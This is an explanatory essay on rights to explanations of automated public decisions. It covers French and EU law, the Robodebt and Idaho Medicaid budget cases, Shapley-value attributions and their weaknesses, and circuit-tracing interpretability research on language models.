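Requests for information about algorithms usually seem to be refused or go unanswered. Researchers at a university near Paris requested information about 14 algorithms used by public and private bodies, ranging from a metro turnstile to a system for estimating the risk of tax fraud (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025, *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*). They received only six replies on the substance, five of which were refusals. The sixth came from the national employment agency, which sent the source code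 of a program that prioritizes emails from job seekers. The sample is small and mixes several legal grounds, so it doesn't show how often a benefits office would explain an award.

Many people never ask for an explanation because the agency has not told them that it used an algorithm. For this reason, the Senate insisted on requiring a notice, against the government's wishes. In December 2020 the member of parliament Paula Forteza (2020), in *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, asked why family benefit decisions still seemed to carry no notice more than four years after the law, even though the technical work needed to add one looked minor. Her question lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in June 2022. Changer de Cap tells claimants to send the request even if their decision has no notice.

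The Defender of Rights found several reasons for poor compliance. Responsibility is often divided among a data protection officer, an official who handles document requests and a ministry's data administrator, with no clear lead. Staff may not recognize a request that doesn't cite the right article. Agencies with more than 50 employees must also publish the rules of their main algorithms, but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so, and some observers say this duty has no effect in practice.

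The Defender recommends staff training, standard request letters and a penalty for not publishing. It also recommends building explanations into the system that makes the decision, and letting people change an input, such as their age, to see the effect on the result. The decree does not cover such "what if" questions.

### What happened in 163 court rulings

Ducros and colleagues searched the public database of administrative court decisions for rulings from June 2022 to August 2024 that cited the article. They found 163, or about six a month. All but two concerned social benefits, and in most of those, claimants were contesting demands to repay alleged overpayments. Claimants suspected that the benefits office had inspected them because of a risk score, which estimates how likely a file is to contain errors or fraud.

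One lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, represented the claimant in about 90 percent of the cases. He had worked in technology law before specializing in benefits, and he told the researchers that his own interest had led to the article's use in benefits cases. The concentration of cases in benefits is therefore weak evidence of where agencies use algorithms most.

The argument succeeded once, in December 2022, when the court in Cergy-Pontoise annulled a demand to repay housing benefit because the decision lacked the notice. Claimants won more than 60 of the other cases at least in part, but on different grounds.

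The courts rejected the argument for several reasons:

- **The algorithm chose whom to inspect, but a person made the decision.** This was by far the most common reason. The score led to an inspection, and an agent then examined the file and found the overpayment, so the courts held that the demand did not rest on the score.
- **The notice is a formality.** In 37 rulings, the courts added that a missing notice does not make a decision unlawful.
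- **The algorithm was not the only basis.** Eight rulings applied the article only to decisions based solely on an algorithm. Five others, including one by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, applied it to decisions based on one "in whole or in part".
- **The claimant had no proof.** Five rulings faulted claimants for not showing that the office had used an algorithm, though the missing notice was what should have told them.

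The third reason seems to conflict with the text. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement no 10* (2018), which the government wrote, notes that the article also covers decisions based only partly on algorithms. But it made the notice a condition of validity only for fully automated decisions. Ducros and colleagues blame this change for much of the confusion.

Separating the inspection from the decision also leaves out a third step, the calculation of what the household owes. If an agent discovers that the household's wages were 2,100 and not 1,800, the excess rises to 800, the reduction rises to 320 and the award falls to 280, so the household has to repay 120 for each month. The agent established the wages, but software presumably calculated the 120, and that calculation seems to fall within the article even if the risk score does not. The rulings are weak evidence of how a court would treat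 a request to order disclosure of how an award was calculated, because they mostly concern the score and none of these claimants made such a request.

Annulment is also the wrong remedy for many people. It helps someone who faces a demand for repayment, but a household that thinks its award of 400 is too low gains little if a court cancels the award for lack of a notice.

### The European right to know the logic

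The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to both companies and public bodies since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, the law authorizes it or the person consents. For these decisions, article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". French law authorizes agencies to make fully automated decisions if they meet several conditions, including being able to explain to the person, in detail, how the processing worked in that case.

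The GDPR's rule is narrower than the French article in that it covers only fully automated decisions. If a caseworker approved a household's award, the benefits office can argue that the decision was not fully automated, but the French article would still apply. The Defender of Rights doubts that this distinction always means much, since an official who approves every result the software produces may not be deciding anything.

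The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted "decision" broadly. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank that receives it relies on it heavily. The Defender asks whether the same reasoning applies to the risk scores of the family benefits offices. Ducros and colleagues are more cautious, because the Court treated the score as a decision separate from the bank's refusal. They suggest that claimants directly challenge their selection for inspection.

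In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must therefore be faithful, that is, it must describe what the system did. A general account of how credit scoring works would not be enough.

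The Court also held that providing a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company could instead explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. For the household, an explanation of a single input's influence might be "with wages of 1,700, your award would have been 440".

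French and European law therefore favor different explanations, since the decree calls for the operations and the Court for an account that a layperson can follow. For a benefit with six rules, an office can satisfy both by sending the whole trace in a short letter. A tax return would need a summary with details on request, as in TurboTax. A sentence about wages of 1,700 would not let anyone check whether the office had used the right rent cap.

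### Does a benefit calculator count as AI?

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It applies when an organization uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR, the article also covers decisions that a human helped make. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for public benefits and granting, reducing or reclaiming them.

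A conventional benefit calculator probably still falls outside the EU AI Act, which defines AI systems as ones that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that carry out operations automatically using rules defined only by people. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition repeat this exclusion and also exclude basic data processing that follows fixed instructions.

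The guidelines count some systems with human-written rules as AI, namely those that reason from knowledge encoded by experts, such as early expert systems for medical diagnosis. MYCIN would therefore probably count as AI, and a spreadsheet that calculates the household's award would not. Software like the IRS Fact Graph, which draws conclusions from incomplete answers, is harder to classify. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final word on the definition.

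The exclusion makes some sense for a law aimed mainly at opaque systems, but it has an odd effect on claimants. They could gain a new right to an explanation under article 86 if an office replaced its formulas with a statistical model, but would have to rely on the GDPR and national law if it kept the formulas, which are much easier to explain.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus. The general start date remained August 2, 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), and article 86 has no separate date. But the amended *Article 113* postpones the main rules on high-risk systems. The new date for systems used in areas such as access to essential services is December 2, 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

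The postponed rules include the one that classifies systems as high-risk. As of December 2026, article 86 is in force, but the classification rule it depends on is not. A claimant could argue that the right to an explanation already exists because article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses. An agency could answer that no system on the list is legally high-risk before December 2027.

### Fraud, secrecy and cost

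The national family benefits fund, CNAF, argued against disclosing how its risk score works because people could use the details to avoid inspection. CADA agreed and refused access to the variables and weights of the current model, but approved the release of variables from models no longer in use.

CNAF later changed its position and published the source code of its current model on January 15, 2026, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. The group and its partners are challenging the scoring before the Conseil d'État, citing an internal CNAF study from 2025 that, by their account, acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects. In January 2026 they expected a public hearing that spring, as the trade union federation Solidaires (2026) also reported. CNAF began using the current model only at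 the start of 2026, so the published code does not explain why an earlier model selected someone in 2025.

The fraud argument is much weaker for the calculation of an award. The rules come from published laws and regulations, and knowing the rent cap does not help anyone get more than 600. A dishonest applicant would have to lie about the rent or the wages, and the office can check both.

Companies rely more on trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice held that a company can't refuse to explain on this ground alone. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. The Court also found that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally ruled out access that would reveal a trade secret. The trade secret objection also arose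 in the United States, over Idaho's formula for care budgets.

According to the Defender, the Conseil d'État has held that an agency needs the owner's consent to release a document it does not own, so the source code of software bought from a supplier can stay private. The decree does not require source code, though, and an office can describe how it calculated an award without releasing the supplier's program. Agencies sometimes also cite the security of their computer systems, but CADA accepts this only if they show the danger with detailed information.

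CADA has itself raised the practical objections of cost and lack of staff. Wagener, one of the researchers on the French study, asked for a full set of CADA's opinions and had to appeal to CADA against its own refusal. In January 2024 CADA replied that it had neither the software nor the staff to anonymize them all, and gave itself a year to release the older ones, but missed that deadline.

In 2018 the Constitutional Council ruled that an agency making fully automated decisions must understand the processing and any changes to it well enough to explain to each person how it was applied to them. An agency therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without human oversight. A benefit calculator with fixed rules easily meets this requirement if the office keeps its old inputs and rules.

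## Robodebt and the Idaho care budgets: calculations that recipients could not check

The right to see how an agency calculated a figure matters most to people whose figure is wrong. Public agencies in Australia and Idaho used simple arithmetic to set figures that recipients could not check, and courts later ruled against both. The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, wrongly demanded money from about 433,000 people who had received benefits. Idaho's scheme set a yearly limit on care for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities.

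### A year's income in 26 equal parts

Australia applies its income test for benefits fortnight by fortnight, so a person with irregular work can be entitled to a different amount each time. Recipients report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the service that pays benefits. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how Robodebt checked those reports between July 2015 and November 2019:

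1. The system took a person's employment income from tax office records, which covered a period much longer than a fortnight.
2. It divided the income evenly among the fortnights in that period.
3. It compared the result with the income the person had reported.
4. If the comparison indicated an overpayment, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update the information.
5. If the person did not explain the difference in time, it recalculated the benefit from the averaged income and demanded the excess.

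Suppose a woman earns $26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and receives benefits from January to June, when she earns nothing. The tax record shows only her total for the year. Under simplified, invented rules, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus half of any income above $200.

| January to June | Her real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | 0 | 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 |
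| Reduction | 0 | 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 400 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | 500 | 100 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | 6,500 | 1,300 |

She received $6,500 and was entitled to all of it, but the system calculates a debt of $5,200 because averaging assigns half of her wages to months when she had no job.

Averaging is accurate for someone with a steady wage, but for others it can make the reduction in benefit too large or too small. This is because earnings below a threshold do not reduce the benefit, and the benefit cannot fall below zero. If a person on benefits all year earns $2,000 and nothing in alternate fortnights, the rules reduce the benefit by $500 every second fortnight, while averaging reduces it by $400 every fortnight. If the earnings alternate between $400 and nothing, the rules reduce the benefit by $100 every second fortnight, while averaging does not reduce it. Peter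 Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry into Robodebt, pointed out in The Conversation that averaging is particularly unlikely to be accurate for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

### What a trace of the debt would have shown

Tracing the $5,200 backward leads to 13 reductions of $400, then to an income of $1,000 a fortnight, and then to $26,000 divided by 26. The branch ends at the tax record, which is accurate, and the arithmetic is right at every step.

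The fault is in the rule that produces the $1,000. The law requires the person's income in that fortnight, which is an input, but the system replaced it with a derived value. The woman could object to that line of the trace without legal knowledge, because she knows she earned nothing in March.

The trace alone does not show whether a debt was lawful. In 2021 the court declared that a debt was invalid if the government had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person earned a constant amount. The same division by 26 could therefore support a valid debt for someone whose payslips showed a steady wage. Both debts would have the same trace, because the payslips are not part of the calculation.

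### What the letters told people

In the first letter, Centrelink told recipients that the tax office's information differed from what they had reported. It warned that if they did not confirm or update their income by a certain date, it would rely on the tax information, which might result in a debt. In the second letter, it stated the amount owed and mentioned the right to a review. As the court describes them, neither letter explained the averaging. The woman in the example could check the $26,000 against her own records, find it correct, and still not know why she owed $5,200.

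To dispute the debt, she would have needed payslips or bank statements. Many people had trouble getting these, sometimes because the fortnights in question were years earlier. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme went back as far as the financial year 2010–11. If people did not pay, the government could take the money from their tax refunds or bank accounts and add a penalty.

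### What officials and lawyers knew

Before the first letter went out, officials knew about the averaging and some doubted that it was legal. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the Royal Commission's findings. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that the law was based on actual fortnightly earnings and that averaging might not be consistent with it. A separate policy advice warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015, officials at the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, told two ministers of the advice that the law would have to change.

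The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging, and the Commission concluded that no reader without further knowledge could have realized it was involved. The proposal stated that no legislation was necessary and that the way of assessing income would not change, which the Commission found to be false. The Commission also found that Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the legal position had reversed. Cabinet therefore approved the calculation without seeing its most important step, which the letters also left out.

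Some recipients contested their debts successfully. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 cases. The government neither changed the system nor appealed to a court, and the scheme continued for another two and a half years.

### Refunds and settlements

In November 2019, in a test case called *Amato*, the government agreed to a court declaration that a debt based on averaging was invalid. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion and collected about $751 million from 381,000 people. In 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the debts. A class action brought another $112 million in 2021. The judge who approved that settlement called Robodebt "a massive failure of public administration", but saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had actually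 known it was unlawful.

The Royal Commission set up in 2022 made thousands of new documents public. Former members of the class action then tried to reopen the case, alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the court set aside its approval of the first settlement and approved another of up to $548.5 million, on top of the original $112 million. The new settlement also compensates people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether the officials committed the alleged wrong. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, more than the $1.7 billion that the whole package of welfare measures containing Robodebt was meant to save.

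### A budget made of additions and subtractions

Through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, Idaho pays for services that let adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor records a person's needs, and the state sets a budget that caps the cost of their services.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho worked through part of the calculation for one woman, K.C. The software used the same starting amount for everyone, $24,476.75. It subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, which makes $30,167.94. It then added and subtracted further amounts for her other answers.

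In July 2011 the state revised the formula. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling in the same case, gives the earlier constant as $54,965.65. The state also changed the amounts attached to the answers and dropped some questions, including whether the person needed help with mobility. The new constant was lower, but that did not necessarily mean a lower budget, since the new amounts for living situation made up some of the difference. Many budgets still fell, and Courthouse News reports that the plaintiffs described cuts of up to 42 percent. The notices gave the new amount but no reason for the change.

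### A trade secret in hidden cells

Ritchie Eppink, a lawyer for the recipients, wrote to ask how the state turned assessments into budgets. The state's lawyers refused to explain and called the system a "trade secret". In *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023), he told a US Senate committee that he obtained the system by court order within weeks of suing in January 2012. It was a Microsoft Excel spreadsheet with the formulas in hidden cells. The state had written the formulas itself, so the refusal did not protect a supplier's product.

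Revealing the formulas did not explain the cuts. Officials testified that budgets had dropped after the state reran its statistical modeling, but none could explain why the new version cut some so severely. Each witness referred the lawyers to a colleague who might know, until the referrals led back to where they started.

### How far the formula was fitted to data

The spreadsheet ran on fixed rules, but its numbers came from statistics. A state employee had used statistical software to predict people's future spending from their assessment results and past spending, and the formulas were based on those predictions. The Ninth Circuit likewise calls the tool a statistical model. People still made important choices. For example, staff came up with the questions in one of the two assessments and never tested whether it measured needs reliably.

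The court rulings do not name the statistical method, but a constant plus an amount for each answer is the form of a linear regression. If that is what the state used, the $3,190.68 means roughly that people of K.C.'s age had cost that much less than otherwise similar people of another age. This pattern in past spending does not explain why K.C. herself needed less care. Unlike a rent cap, which can be justified by citing the regulation that sets it, a fitted amount is an estimate whose accuracy depends on the data behind it.

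Idaho's data were poor. The District Court's ruling allows a count of the records that survived each step:

| Step | Records left |
|---|---|
| Starting set, from 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 |
| Without plainly erroneous records | about 2,200 |
| Without Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems | about 1,570 |
| Without most incomplete or unbelievable records, such as a budget of $24 million | 998 |
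| Usable by the statistical software | 733 |

The judge put the loss at 66 percent, which fits a count that starts from the 2,200 records, but the loss from the full set was 79 percent. The state argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant sample. The judge replied that so many known errors pointed to substantial unknown ones. The state's own analyst had also found that one region was substantially underrepresented.

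A trace of K.C.'s budget would have let her catch a wrong age or living situation, but it would not have shown her that the amounts were estimated from bad records, because such amounts look the same in a trace as ones estimated from good records.

### What the judge held on notice and reliability

The state tried three times to write an acceptable notice, and the judge rejected all three. The first, in 2012, came with a copy of the person's budget calculation and assessment, but the judge found it inadequate because it did not explain why the budget had changed. The second listed factors that might have affected a budget, but not which ones had affected the recipient's, according to the ruling as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014). The third let an assessor tick a box to confirm that a person's abilities had changed without explaining how she knew.

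A recipient whose budget was cut needs a contrastive explanation, which compares this year's calculation with last year's. Suppose a budget falls from $50,000 to $34,000. Putting last year's assessment answers into the new formula gives $36,000. The new formula accounts for $14,000 of the cut and the new answers for $2,000, although the split could differ somewhat if the answers were changed before the formula. The recipient would then know that disputing the assessment could recover only a small part of the money.

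The judge assessed the tool's reliability largely from the state's own figures. Officials estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to between 10 and 15 percent of participants. When staff still reviewed budgets on request, they raised 62 percent of those they reviewed. That figure probably overstates the tool's overall error rate, because people with inadequate budgets had the most reason to ask. The state knew that it should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so. The judge held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process.

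The judge also examined the inputs. Assessors copied scores by hand from a booklet of about 20 pages onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state barred the booklet from appeal hearings because its publisher held the copyright, but the judge ordered the state to let people use the relevant pages. A trace that ended at the score would not have helped someone whose assessor had added it up wrongly.

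### A settlement still without a new system

The parties first agreed that participants and the public could inspect and copy the state's budget formulas and methods. A wider settlement later in 2016 required a new budget system. According to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, the settlement also promised clearer notices, copies of the scored assessment booklet and a written standard for getting a higher budget.

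The state missed a three-year deadline to fix the system, according to an order in *K.W. v. Armstrong* from the US District Court for the District of Idaho, which set a new deadline of June 2022. In 2023 the two sides returned to court over access to the manual for a new assessment. The publisher sold the manual online for $130. The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. In November 2025 the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the recipients, reported on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that the state had still not introduced a fair system.

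### Would explanations have prevented the harm?

The case for explanations is strongest for Robodebt's recipients. A line in the letter such as "we assumed that you earned $1,000 in each fortnight from January to June" would have shown many of them what was wrong. It would also have revealed that thousands of disputed debts shared one step. Nobody tested such a letter, so its effect is a guess, but recipients would at least have known which payslips to look for.

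Some people would probably have paid anyway. The auditors in Ye and Johnson's experiment found advice more acceptable when it came with an explanation, and an official letter with correct arithmetic and a true tax figure could be persuasive too. The 2021 judgment describes many benefit recipients as poorly placed to understand or challenge a debt. The tribunal decisions are a more serious problem for the claim, because in those cases someone had understood the averaging, contested it and won, and the government kept using it for everyone else.

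The Idaho recipients could not have shown that the tool was unreliable without the formulas and the data, but disclosure alone was far from enough. They also needed three experts, who cost more than $40,000, and over 2,000 hours of legal work. An injunction restored the budgets. It at first covered only the people who had sued and was extended to all participants two years later.

The judge wrote that notice and an explanation "will mean little" if a disabled person has to appeal alone. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and a service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. He therefore ordered the state to make sure each person had a suitable representative before it confirmed a cut.

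The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also combined explanation with ways to act on it. It recommended that agencies that automate decisions explain the process in plain language, offer a clear path to review, and give independent experts access to the business rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the benefits agency alert senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues, so that one person's successful appeal could lead to a change in the rule. For the period before any calculation runs, it recommended that every new policy proposal in the budget process state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on that question go to Cabinet with the proposal.

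## Traces compared with explanations of statistical models

Idaho took the numbers in its budget formula from data, but the formula only added and subtracted. Once the recipients' lawyers had the spreadsheet, they could follow a budget line by line. Many statistical models can't be followed this way. Suppose a benefits office replaced the household's six rules with a neural network, a model made of layers of small units that each compute a weighted sum and pass the result on. The office would train the network on past awards by adjusting the weights until the output came close to what the office had paid.

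With a trained model, the office could still print every step of a calculation, and every step would be correct. But a line in the printout might read "unit 212 = 0.37", where unit 212 mixes wages, rent and the number of children in proportions set by training. Unlike the household's excess of 500, which is defined as the income above the threshold, unit 212 has no definition that tells a reader what its value means. Researchers therefore often estimate how such a model's output responds to its inputs instead of trying to interpret its internal steps.

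*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) says that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but that a complex model needs a simpler "explanation model" that approximates it for one prediction. The paper's tool for this, SHAP, uses Shapley values. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) calls SHAP the best-known method of its kind.

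### Shapley values

In game theory, Shapley values divide what a team has won among its players. In a calculation, the inputs take the place of the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between the actual result and a reference result. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a reference value for every input.
2. Start with all inputs at their reference values, switch them to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the result changes at each switch.
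3. Repeat this for every possible order of the inputs.
4. Average the changes for each input over all the orders.

In symbols, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. v(S) is the result when the inputs in S have their actual values and all others have their reference values. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the fraction is the share of orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

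The household's award falls from 400 to 0 when its wages rise by 1,000 to 2,800 and one of its two children leaves. If only the wages had changed, the reduction would have been 600 and the award 0, a change of −400. If only the child had left, the threshold would have been 1,250, the reduction 300 and the award 300, a change of −100. Changing one input at a time, as the influence measure for business accounts does, therefore gives losses that add up to 500, although the household lost only 400. The total is too high because the higher wages already bring the award down to zero, so the child's departure cannot lower it further.

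Shapley values avoid the overshoot by averaging over the two possible orders:

| Order | Change from wages | Change from the child leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Wages first | 400 to 0: −400 | 0 to 0: none |
| Child first | 300 to 0: −300 | 400 to 300: −100 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −350 | −50 |

The two values add up to −400. The method also attributes changes to inputs in cases where the influence measure attributes none. When a household's rent and the rent cap both rise from 600 to 700, the method attributes half of the 100 increase in the maximum award to each.

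*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties of Shapley values. The values add up exactly to the amount being divided, inputs that play the same part get the same value, and an input that never affects the result gets zero. If a model is the sum of two others, each input's value is the sum of its values in those two models. No other way of dividing a result among inputs has all four properties.

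Calculating Shapley values exactly can take a lot of computing time, because the number of combinations of actual and reference values doubles with each input. Four inputs have 16 combinations, and 20 inputs have more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP evaluates a sample of the combinations and estimates the Shapley values from it by weighted linear regression. For the function that returns the largest of several numbers, which benefit rules often use, they give a faster method whose running time grows only with the square of the number of inputs.

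For a linear model with independent inputs, Shapley values can be computed without sampling, because each input's value is its weight times its difference from the average. Idaho's formula subtracted $3,190.68 from K.C.'s budget because of her age. If half of all participants had the same subtraction and the others had no adjustment for age, the Shapley value of her age would be −$1,595.34, because the average participant loses that much. A trace would show the full $3,190.68. Both numbers are correct, but a recipient checking her budget against the formula would find only the $3,190.68.

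### One award, explained two ways

The trace of the household's new award consists of these lines:

| Derived value | This month |
|---|---|
| Income | 2,800 + 200 = 3,000 |
| Threshold | 1,000 + 250 × 1 = 1,250 |
| Excess | 3,000 − 1,250 = 1,750 |
| Maximum award | min(700, 600) = 600 |
| Reduction | 0.4 × 1,750 = 700 |
| Award | max(0, 600 − 700) = 0 |

The claimant learns that her income exceeded the threshold by 1,750 and that the floor of zero applied. She can check every number against her payslip and the published rates. She can also work out that the reduction is 100 larger than the maximum award, so her income would have to fall by more than 250 before she received anything.

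She cannot tell from the trace why she lost 400. Comparing it with last month's trace, she can see that two inputs changed but not which mattered more. The Shapley values, −350 and −50, give each input's share of the loss.

But the attribution values leave out the threshold, the withdrawal rate and the floor. They also make poor predictions, though readers may well use them that way. A value of −50 suggests that the award would rise by 50 if the child moved back in, but it would stay at 0. If the wages fell back to 1,800, the award would rise by 300, not 350.

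Shapley values also hide mistakes in the rules. Suppose the program used an outdated rent cap of 550 in both months. Last month's award would have been 350, and the Shapley values would be −300 for the wages and −50 for the child. Nothing in these figures would look wrong, but the trace would contain the line "maximum award 550", which a claimant who knows the current cap could dispute.

An office that uses written rules can offer both a trace and an attribution. It needs only four runs of the rules to compute exact Shapley values for two changes, and it can print the trace beside them. An office that uses a neural network can offer only the attribution, so the disputes over Shapley values matter much more there.

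### Disputes over Shapley attributions

Most of the objections concern the function v in the formula. The proof that only Shapley values have the desired properties applies once someone has defined what it means for an input to be absent. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* points out that each choice of v produces its own set of values, and that SHAP's choice can produce misleading scores. It proposes a different function and calls the results "corrected SHAP scores".

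Shapley values depend on the reference case. Suppose the office explains the zero award by comparing the claimant with a typical applicant who earns 2,400, has no children, and has the same rent and other income. That applicant also gets nothing, so the Shapley values must sum to zero, with −30 for the wages and +30 for the child. The number of children now counts in the claimant's favor, although it counted against her in the comparison with last month.

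*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median as that point can fundamentally change the attribution. SHAP usually compares a case with a set of background cases. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), repeated runs with different background sets can therefore produce different explanations of the same prediction.

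*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example from integrated gradients, a related method, in which switching from a zero baseline to an average baseline reverses the sign of most inputs' attributions. The paper does not consider this a failure, since each baseline answers a different question. It instead faults researchers who do not state their baseline or who present one result as the only correct one. This argument is convincing when the person already has a reference in mind, as a claimant has last month's award. It helps less when a bank refuses a first-time applicant and picks the comparison for her.

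Switching inputs one at a time creates impossible cases. For example, if a program takes the number of children and childcare costs as inputs, some combinations will have no children but childcare costs of 300. Written rules still define an answer for such a case, but a fitted model returns a number for a case unlike any in its training data, and that number goes into the average.

The usual remedy is to fill in absent inputs only with values that occur together with the known ones. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values this way, but some of their approximations treat the inputs as independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the remedy as intractable except in special cases, because it requires estimating how all the inputs vary together. *RelShap* (2026) instead looks for fixed dependencies between the columns of a table and uses them to fill in absent values.

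The remedy can also credit an input that the model never uses. Suppose a program pays 250 per child and never reads the number of school meal accounts, but every child has exactly one account. If the average household has one child, a household with two children gets 250 more than average. If the calculation varies each input independently, the number of children accounts for all 250. If it instead fills in absent inputs based on the known ones, the number of meal accounts reveals the number of children, so each input is credited with 125. Critics and defenders agree that a Shapley value means little unless its publisher states which version it is.

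Anyone who chooses the background data can influence the explanation. A lender that wanted to hide how heavily its model weighs age could compare each applicant with people of the same age, and age would then receive almost no attribution. *RelShap* cites earlier work, known as Fool SHAP, which showed that manipulated or heavily skewed background data can distort explanations substantially, but argues that the choice has little effect as long as the background data resemble the model's training data. An auditor with access to the model can check this or use different background data, but a person who only receives a letter explaining the decision can do neither.

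### Rudin's case for models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), Rudin rejects explaining black-box models for decisions such as bail or medical treatment. She argues that doing so is likely to perpetuate bad practices and can cause serious harm, and that developers should build models that people can interpret from the start. A simplified account of a complicated model has to differ from it somewhere, and the person affected cannot tell whether the account is wrong about her own case. This problem does not arise when people can read the model itself.

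The main objection to interpretable models is that they may be less accurate. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Rudin and David Carlson reply in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, and that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. One of their examples is Google's decision during the 2018 California wildfires to replace the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model.

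Tax software and benefit calculators already meet Rudin's standard, since people wrote every step. But someone can read each rule without understanding the whole. According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), people have historically called a model interpretable if they could summarize its overall behavior succinctly. Nobody can do that for the 3,030 facts in Direct File or the tens of thousands of calculation statements in TurboTax.

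A large set of readable rules still has an advantage over a black box, because a single case uses only some of the rules and a reader can trace those. General questions, such as whether any family loses money by earning more, are harder because the answer is not visible in any one rule. Someone has to search for such families by running the program on many cases.

The Idaho budgets are also a difficult case for Rudin's position. The formula was close to what she recommends, but reading it did not reveal the poor data behind the amounts, so people still have to ask where each amount came from.

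### Circuit tracing in language models

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, tried to reconstruct a network's internal steps instead of only measuring its responses. A language model is a very large neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its individual units, or neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore built the graph from different parts:

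1. They trained a second set of units, called features, to reproduce what the neurons compute, with a penalty that kept most features inactive at any moment. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas.
2. They put the features in place of the neurons, which gives a "replacement model".
3. For one prompt, they added correction terms for whatever the features got wrong. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine the earlier words that the model draws on, as they were in the original model. The output then matches the original exactly.
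4. They drew a node for each token, active feature, correction term and likely output, and weighted each arrow by how much one node adds to the next.
5. They removed the nodes and arrows with little effect on the output.
6. They read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, named the features and grouped similar ones.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features inside the original model and activated the California ones, and the output changed to Sacramento.

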